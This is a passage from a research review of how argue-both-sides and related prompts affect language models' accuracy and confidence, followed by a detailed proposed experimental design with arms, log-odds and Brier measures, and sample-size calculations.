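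The overall accuracy figures show the minimum share of right answers that each model lost. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.3%, so it lost at least 5.6% of its right answers, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones. GPT-4o mini lost at least 2.7%, Llama 3 8B at least 10% and Qwen2 1.5B at least 21%. The true order could differ because these are minimums, but they give no reason to think that the stronger models lost a larger share. This is consistent with the flip rates in the Qwen family, which fell as model size increased.

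Aya 35B is the exception. It had the highest plain score on this test, 85.8%, but fell to 76.2% with the version of the prompt that asks for implicit assumptions, losing at least 11% of its right answers. Chain-of-thought lowered its score to 82.4%, so only part of the drop is common to both prompts. Aya best fits the idea of a capable model arguing itself out of correct answers, though Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini had plain scores nearly as high and lost far less.

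These losses could come from real doubt, from a persuasive bad argument, or from following the instruction to choose by the strongest argument, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. The results also come from single runs, without a control that neutrally asked the question again, although chance alone is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell or stayed level in all eight models.

Khan's results on GPT-5 are another possible case of interference. GPT-5 made 79 errors with Sculpting and 48 with chain-of-thought. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. With chain-of-thought, GPT-5 took this to mean that Ben's phone is two years old. With Sculpting, which forbids outside common sense, it added two years to Suzy's one and got three. Khan concludes that rules that protect a mid-level model from mistakes become "Handcuffs" on a more advanced one,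 and calls this reversal a "Prompting Inversion".

The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the name suggests. On GPT-4o, Sculpting led by 97 right answers to 93 on 100 problems, with one run per prompt. On GPT-5, it trailed chain-of-thought by 2.4 points but matched the plain prompt. Khan's identifier for GPT-5 contains a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model, so it is unclear which model produced the answers. Sculpting's ban on common sense also takes away knowledge the model needs, whereas an argue-both-sides prompt lets it use everything it knows.

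A prompt can spoil as many right answers when the total score stays level as when it falls. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, compared answers to the same 120 mathematics questions under different reasoning prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B got 88 right both with chain-of-thought and with a prompt that asked for a draft of the key steps. The second prompt fixed ten answers that were wrong under chain-of-thought and spoiled ten that were right.

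Zhang and Zhang also found losses caused by brevity rather than doubt. A prompt asking for very short intermediate steps lowered Qwen's total of correct answers from 88 to 56, turning 37 right answers wrong and correcting five wrong ones. In a later test with a similar request for brevity, Qwen typically wrote only about four tokens, so it hardly reasoned at all. But the short-step prompt raised Phi-4 Mini Reasoning's total from 83 to 98. On 60 of the questions, a concise prompt corrected 14 of Phi's wrong answers. Phi had run out of tokens on all 14 with the full chain-of-thought prompt, but it finished 12 of them with the concise one. Response length could also affect Argument Generation, since ten arguments take far more space than one chain of reasoning.

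*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, became 3.7% less accurate when its answer came from several samples instead of one. It failed on 23% of the easy problems it had solved with a single sample. The paper suggests that the model had good initial intuitions but second-guessed them when it had to produce several lines of reasoning.

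That explanation is doubtful because the usual form of this method draws each sample separately and then takes a vote, so one sample can't make the model doubt another. Some of the 23% may also have been right the first time by luck, which asking again with a neutral prompt would reveal. The finding is a reason to test strong models for interference, but it provides little evidence about whether arguing both sides causes it.

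### Whether prompts matter less as models improve

Other studies test whether prompting in general becomes less useful as models get better. *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models build graphs, or networks of nodes and links, from 800 written instructions. Each model received four prompts, which varied in whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning and whether they included worked examples. The researchers scored the graphs' quality from 0 to 1 and measured how much each model's average score varied between prompts.

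Prompt choice mattered most for the three weakest models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.022 to 0.027 across prompts. It mattered least for two models in the middle (0.007 and 0.008) and more for the three strongest (0.015 to 0.018). A straight line fitted to the results slopes down by 0.073 per unit of quality, but the slope's 95% interval, −0.135 to +0.002, just includes zero.

Stronger models' scores can vary less between prompts even when some prompts help them as much as they help weaker models, and the effects differed more between model families than the overall trend suggests. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of all three Qwen3.5 models, by 0.052 for the smallest and 0.050 for the largest, which has roughly ten times as many parameters. The same technique lowered the scores of the weaker GPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, by about 0.04 and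 made almost no difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Wei and colleagues left out models that specialise in reasoning, and none of their prompts asked for arguments on both sides.

Of the models Sun tested, the largest gained the most from self-critique. On the free-text version of TruthfulQA, self-critique added six points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, three for Llama 3 8B, six for Qwen2.5-7B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The 2024 conjecture would suggest the opposite, but the comparison has problems. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the judges, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Sample size also mattered, as Llama 3 8B gained 12 points on the first 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817.

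The criticism may not have caused the gains. In a test with 200 questions, Llama 3 8B scored 73.5% after criticising and revising its answer, and the same after rewriting it without criticism. After self-critique, the model's overall gain across all 817 questions was significant, but 43 answers got worse while 68 improved.

Reasoning modes also help the strongest models most in some tests. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) has models sort astronomical observations into five classes. Turning on extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 48.9% to 60.6%, and raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model by at least seven points each. The middle-sized Qwen3.5 model scored about the same either way, and the 4-billion-parameter one did worse with reasoning on. Developers train models to use these modes, so the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar instruction in a prompt. The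 task was also hard enough to leave the strongest models plenty of room to improve.

Models trained to reason can respond very differently to the same instruction. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that chain-of-thought and a more structured prompt based on search algorithms helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task, but both hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification. A prompt can thus reduce a model's right answers by leading it to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

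## How to test for a forced loss of confidence

To show why a model loses right answers under a both-sides prompt, an experiment has to measure the probability the model gives the right answer after the arguments and after a simple repeat of the question. Researchers have already used most parts of the design proposed here, but in separate experiments, many of them on how models respond when a user disagrees.

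The researcher gives several models of different sizes about 1,300 four-option questions to find out which ones each model answers correctly. Each model then replies to every question 12 times in each of nine conditions, or arms.

### Choosing questions without creating the effect

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of 1,000 questions and a 55% chance on the other half. The researcher asks each question once and keeps those the model gets right, which will be about 475 of the easier ones and 275 of the harder ones. If the researcher asks these 750 questions again and changes nothing, the model will get about

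475 × 0.95 + 275 × 0.55 = 602.5

of them right, or 80%. About one right answer in five turns wrong with no treatment at all. Most of the losses (124 out of 148) come from the harder questions, where the first answer was often lucky. If a both-sides prompt then leaves 78% of the answers right, it has cost two points, not 22.

The remedy is to sort the questions with one set of samples and measure the baseline with another. The model first answers each question 12 times under the plain prompt, and its most common answer counts as its usual answer. The researcher uses these samples only to sort the questions, then asks each question 12 more times in new sessions. This second set, the neutral re-ask, is the main comparison for every other arm. Questions whose usual answer is wrong stay in the experiment because they show whether a prompt corrects errors.

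Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how large this kind of error can be. They sampled recent models' answers to each moral question 21 times, then replayed conversations to the models with and without one line of user pushback. When the earlier answer in a replay was one the model had given in only a minority of its samples, an opposing opinion moved nine of ten models towards their usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points. The wording of the pushback hardly mattered, and the models were mostly returning to what they would normally have said.

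The tester has to re-ask the question in a new session, as with the argue-both-sides prompt, because models tend to stick to an earlier answer they can see.

Token probabilities are less affected by lucky draws, but they change with the order of the options. A researcher who uses them should select questions with one set of option orders and measure the baseline with another.

A model can also pick the right option without knowing the answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, guarded against this by keeping only questions that the model had also answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts without seeing any options. For the median question they kept, the model answered correctly in 19 of the 20 attempts.

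### What the arms compare

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the core of this test. Seventeen language models rated the plausibility of an answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw the answer alone, with an argument for it, with an argument against it, or with both. The table gives the average ratings for the half of the 100 questions that came from CommonSenseQA.

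| Answer and raters | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, OpenAI models | 4.30 | 4.55 | 2.56 | 3.76 |
| Wrong answer, OpenAI models | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.48 | 2.49 |
| Right answer, other models | 3.64 | 3.95 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Wrong answer, other models | 2.40 | 3.32 | 1.94 | 2.70 |

With both arguments in view, the models rated right answers as less plausible and wrong answers as more plausible. The gap between them shrank from 2.06 to 1.27 points for OpenAI's models and from 1.24 to 0.58 for the others. A forced loss of confidence would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, which Palta and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. The models rated each answer separately and never had to choose between them. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and no condition included neutral text of the same length.

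The nine arms fill these gaps.

| Arm | What precedes the answer | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral re-ask | Nothing but the question | Chance and selection error |
| Unrelated text | A passage on another subject, as long as the arguments | The length of the context |
| Neutral description | An account of what each option means, with no case for or against it | Time spent on the options |
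| For only | Arguments for the model's usual answer | The boost from one-sided reasoning |
| Against only | Arguments against the usual answer | Objections without a defence |
| Both sides, support first | For each option, an argument for it and then one against it | The main effect |
| Both sides, objections first | The same, with each pair reversed | The order of the arguments |
| Both sides, other author | Two-sided arguments by another model | Who wrote the arguments, and how well |
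| Sceptical instruction | "Your first impression may be wrong", with no arguments | Implied criticism |

Arguing for and against each of four options takes eight arguments, so the full version is 16 sentences long at two sentences per argument. The other arms that contain arguments or descriptions should have the same total length. The model first writes its text without choosing an answer. All nine arms then end with the same instruction to take account of everything the model knows and give its overall judgement.

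In the three both-sides arms, the researcher also goes back to just before that line and replaces it with "choose the option with the strongest argument". Both endings follow the same arguments, so any difference in the results comes from the instruction about how to decide. Huang and Zhang used the same principle when they deleted the line of pushback and left the rest of the conversation unchanged.

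Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy had models do both steps of this procedure in one reply. The researcher should run their original wording on some of the questions to check that separating the steps hasn't removed the effect. Their version of TruthfulQA also included 60 questions on which "None of the Answers are Correct" replaced the right option. Such questions need a separate analysis, because almost the only way to argue for that option is to argue against all the others.

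The arm in which another model argues both sides needs at least two such models, one weaker and one stronger than the model that judges. If a capable model loses confidence because its own bad arguments are so persuasive, a weaker model's arguments should lower its confidence less. The models that write the arguments should also come from different developers, because OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than the others to GPT-4o's arguments, and Palta and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models favoured those arguments.

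### Small differences in wording

The arms of an experiment can differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in SycEval, a test of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy). SycEval reported that objections swayed models more when they came before the model's answer than after it. But in the two weaker forms of the objection, only the version given before the model answered named a particular answer.

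Gupta and colleagues built the missing version and found that naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When naming was held equal across conditions, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests. In the proposed design, the for-only and against-only arms name one option, so they need a separate version of the neutral description that describes only that option.

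Moving the formatting instruction, "answer with only the letter," from the objection to the original question also changed how often the models abandoned right answers. The rate rose by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The instruction should therefore stay in the same place in every arm of the test. Researchers should also try several wordings of each prompt, since a wording may suit one model better than another.

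Even neutral text can change how a model reasons. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare before mathematics problems. On Olympiad-level problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In another test, Qwen3-32B rated its confidence in partly finished solutions. It gave the highest rating to 62.0% of them with no added text, 68.0% of the same solutions after 128 tokens of irrelevant text, and 90.4% after 16,000 tokens.

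If unrelated text raises a model's confidence, using it as the only baseline could make an argue-both-sides prompt look worse than it is. Suppose average stated confidence is 80% after a neutral re-ask, 88% after unrelated text and 80% after two-sided arguments. Compared with the unrelated text, the arguments seem to have lowered confidence by eight points, although the model is as confident as it was after the neutral re-ask. A drop should count as a forced loss only if confidence is lower after the arguments than after both the neutral re-ask and the unrelated text.

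### Measuring the change

The main measure is the change in the log-odds of the right answer. If the model gives that answer probability p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A fall in confidence from 90% to 60% lowers the log-odds by 1.79, and a fall from 99% to 95% lowers them by 1.65. The second fall is only four percentage points, but the implied chance of error rises fivefold. Log-odds can exaggerate changes very close to certainty. A fall from 99.99% to 99.9% lowers them by 2.30, more than either of the other falls, though it is only 0.09 percentage points. The results should therefore be reported in percentage points as well.

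To read p, the researcher adds a fixed cue such as "Final answer: (" after the closing instruction and takes the token probabilities of the four letters. Lee chose this method after pilot tests in which software that searched replies for an answer often picked up options the model had only mentioned. Because one reading after a long reply can hide doubt, the researcher averages over the 12 sets of arguments. If the model gives the right option 98% after nine of them and 10% after the other three, its confidence is

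(9 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.10) / 12 = 0.76

When a model's token probabilities aren't available, its confidence has to be estimated from the share of right answers among the 12 replies. If all 12 are right, the log-odds are infinite, so the usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers, which gives ln(12.5 / 0.5), or about 3.2.

The model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, should stay at its normal value. Gupta and colleagues note that with randomness switched off, a model that would abandon its answer in 20% of replies never appears to abandon it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also shows how this setting can distort a score. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions from one-third to 100%. It scores 67% on average, but 75% with randomness switched off, because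 it then gets every question right where its chance exceeds 50%.

Raw token probabilities also need correcting for overconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,000 questions and ran their experiment on 1,000 others. A researcher comparing prompts should fit the correction once, under the plain prompt, and apply it to every prompt. Fitting a separate correction for each prompt could remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

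Stated confidence is a secondary measure. In a separate pass, the model can rate its answer on the ten-level scale that Kumaran and colleagues used, which runs from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It can do this once with the arguments in its context and once without them. If confidence drops only when the arguments are present, the drop may reflect a change in how the model talks about its answer more than a change in how likely it is to give that answer.

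The researcher also counts answer flips, repairs, and replies that contain no usable answer. Leaving out unusable replies could hide a loss, since a model may run out of space mid-objection. Huang and Zhang excluded them, then checked whether their main results on fixed-format answers would keep the same sign if every unusable reply were counted in the same direction.

### Scoring confidence on every question

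Log-odds on right answers show whether confidence fell, but not whether the fall was a good thing. The Brier score helps with that. It is the average squared gap between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. For a model that gives ten answers at 95% confidence and gets eight right, the score is

(8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.1825

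At 80% confidence, the score improves to 0.16. At 65%, it is 0.1825, the same as at 95%, so being 15 points underconfident worsens the score as much as being 15 points overconfident.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Expected calibration error lacks this property. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated answers to 100,000 questions of random difficulty. A method that reported 50% confidence every time had a calibration error of zero, although its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was worse, at 0.25 compared with 0.17 for a method with access to each question's difficulty.

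The score has to cover all questions, including those the model first got wrong, because any loss of confidence worsens the Brier score on right answers and improves it on wrong ones. Model size can also affect results on the two groups differently. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models were less likely to abandon right answers when users offered opinions, but not necessarily more likely to correct wrong ones.

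### Saturation, position, memory and hidden reasoning

When a model is almost certain, a real loss of confidence may be too small to detect. Huang and Zhang point out that even 21 identical answers in a row are compatible with a 13% chance of a different one. For 12 in a row, the figure is 22%. Confident answers may also move less. On the moral questions, an opposing opinion shifted answers about 40 points more when a model's own samples had disagreed than when they had all agreed.

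A test made up of easy questions could make a harmful prompt look safe. The researcher should include many questions that the model gets right 60–95% of the time, report results separately for each band of confidence, and weight the bands to match the original set of questions when calculating an overall average. Without the weighting, the sample would not represent the original set, and an average drop in confidence on right answers would be harder to call unjustified.

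Models can favour an option because of its position. The 12 replies to each question should therefore be split evenly across four orders of the options, with the right answer in a different position in each. The arguments should follow the same order, so that the case for the right answer comes early as often as late. Using four options also avoids a bias that affects yes-or-no questions. On arithmetic problems, a fairly confident opposing opinion shifted models' replies towards "no" by 13.5 points on average, beyond what a consistent change of verdict would produce.

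Another problem with published tests is that a model may have seen the answers in training. Its confidence in a memorised answer could be unusually hard to lower, and larger models may have memorised more answers. A program can generate new questions instead. Huang and Zhang wrote one that updates two counters over a number of rounds, and the question is whether one of them ends above a threshold. Adding rounds makes the question harder, and moving the threshold can bring the question closer to the point where a particular model is unsure.

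A program can also check arguments about generated problems, which helps the researcher judge whether a loss of confidence was justified. The researcher can supply objections known to be sound or unsound, such as a calculation with one altered step. A model that reasons well should lose confidence only when the objection is sound. But models resist bad arguments better in mathematics than in most subjects, so half the questions should be newly written factual ones.

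A model that reasons before it answers may already consider objections in its hidden reasoning, even when given a plain prompt. Telling it to argue both sides would then add little, and a result near zero wouldn't show that such arguments are harmless. Huang and Zhang couldn't switch off this reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so the main test should use open-weight models whose reasoning can be turned on and off, and run every arm both ways. Researchers should also record the length of the hidden reasoning in each arm, since a long prompt can shorten it.

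### Comparing weaker and stronger models

Testing the conjecture about capability requires at least four or five model sizes from one family, so that differences in training aren't mistaken for differences in capability. Even then, one unusual model could make the results misleading. Among the six families De Marez and colleagues tested, Qwen3 14B broke the general pattern for models above 7 billion parameters. Testing a second family would help show whether a trend is general.

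Flips are the wrong measure for this comparison, because a stronger model usually starts out surer of the right answer. De Marez and colleagues separated the two influences. On a question with one right and one wrong option, the log-odds after pressure are the starting log-odds plus the shift that the pressure causes. The difference between a large and a small model is therefore

difference after pressure = difference at the start + difference in the shifts

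One study tested 56 models under social pressure, such as an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer. From the smallest to the largest instruction-tuned model in each family, the starting log-odds in favor of the right answer rose by a median of 7.68, while the shift caused by pressure became less harmful by a median of 1.44. The larger models gave up fewer right answers mainly because their starting log-odds were higher. The conjecture about arguing both sides concerns the shift.

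Larger models may also produce larger scores overall, which would make every shift look bigger. De Marez and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing instruction-tuned models with their base models. The instruction-tuned models seemed to move 2.67 units further under pressure, but their log-odds were also spread 3.9 times as widely. Relative to each model's own spread, the difference was no longer clear. Using a separate set of questions to correct each model's probabilities reduces the problem, and results should be reported with and without this correction.

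The researcher then matches questions on baseline confidence, for example by comparing those on which the small model is 80–90% confident with those on which the large one is. This matching can bring the selection error back. Questions on which a strong model seems only 85% confident include some where its score was low by chance, while a weak model's 85% questions include some where its score was high by chance. On a second measurement, the strong model's confidence will tend to rise and the weak model's to fall. The researcher should therefore use the selection samples to match questions and the neutral re-ask to measure the baseline.

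A regression can estimate whether the effect of the prompt depends on capability:

log-odds = question + a × prompt + b × capability + c × prompt × capability

"Prompt" is 1 for the both-sides arm and 0 for the neutral re-ask, and "question" adjusts for differences in difficulty between questions. Capability can be the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. The coefficient c is the interaction, which should be negative if the conjecture is right. Suppose two models both start at 85%, and the prompt lowers the small one to 80% and the large one to 72%. Their log-odds fall by 0.35 and 0.79, so the interaction for the step from small to large is −0.44.

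### How many questions

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two conditions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. ω² is the variance of the true difference across questions, σ² is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, averaged across questions, and K is the number of answers per question in each condition.

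Suppose the prompt's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points (ω² = 0.04), and σ² is 0.10 in both arms. Both figures are guesses that a pilot study should replace. To detect an average loss of three points, the researcher then needs about 2,090 questions that the model usually gets right if it answers each once, or about 490 if it answers each 12 times.

Detecting a three-point difference between two models' losses of confidence takes twice as many correctly answered questions, about 990, because the errors of both comparisons add up. If the models are right on three-quarters of the questions, the starting set needs about 1,320. Detecting a 1.5-point difference would take four times as many. With five models, nine arms and the selection samples, the experiment requires about 790,000 replies, close to the 760,000 replays that Huang and Zhang ran.

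More replies don't make up for too few questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that can run this kind of calculation, warns against treating repeated samples as independent, because that understates the error. One of De Marez and colleagues' comparisons had 28,704 observations but only 87 distinct questions. In it, instruction tuning lowered flips by 7.0 points, a result that held up when they allowed for the choice of questions but not when they allowed for the choice of models. Results from five model sizes can likewise show a trend within a family, but they are weak evidence about models in general.

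The researcher should name the two main comparisons in advance, since nine arms and several measures create many opportunities for a chance finding. The first compares the both-sides prompt with the neutral re-ask on right answers, and the second tests whether that difference varies with the model's capability. Failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that a prompt does no harm. Gupta and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is reliably smaller than a limit chosen beforehand. That limit could be two points here.

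### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations may be partly right, and comparing the arms can give a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Suppose confidence in right answers falls by eight points with the "strongest argument" ending, by five with the "overall judgement" ending and by two with the sceptical instruction alone. If the effects simply add up, about three of the eight points come from the model ranking the arguments instead of using its prior knowledge, about two from implied criticism, and the other three from the arguments themselves.

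To confirm the 2024 conjecture, self-deception would also have to cost stronger models more at the same baseline confidence.

| Explanation | Confidence in right answers, compared with the neutral re-ask | Answers that were wrong at first | Sceptical instruction alone | "Overall judgement" instead of "strongest argument" | Brier score over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | Falls, but less with a weaker model's arguments | Switches to other wrong options as well as to the right one | Little change | The loss remains | Worse |
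| Replaced prior | Falls towards the accuracy of the model's ranking | Many repairs if the model ranks arguments well | Little change | Most of the loss disappears | Worse if the model ranks less accurately than it answers |
| Deference to implied criticism | Falls, most of all in the against-only arm | Confidence falls about as much as on right answers | Falls about as much as with arguments | Little change | Worse if the model was well calibrated |
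| Better calibration | Falls only where confidence exceeded accuracy | Confidence falls further than on right answers | No clear prediction | Little change | Better |
| Random resampling | No difference | No more repairs than on the neutral re-ask | No difference | No difference | No difference |
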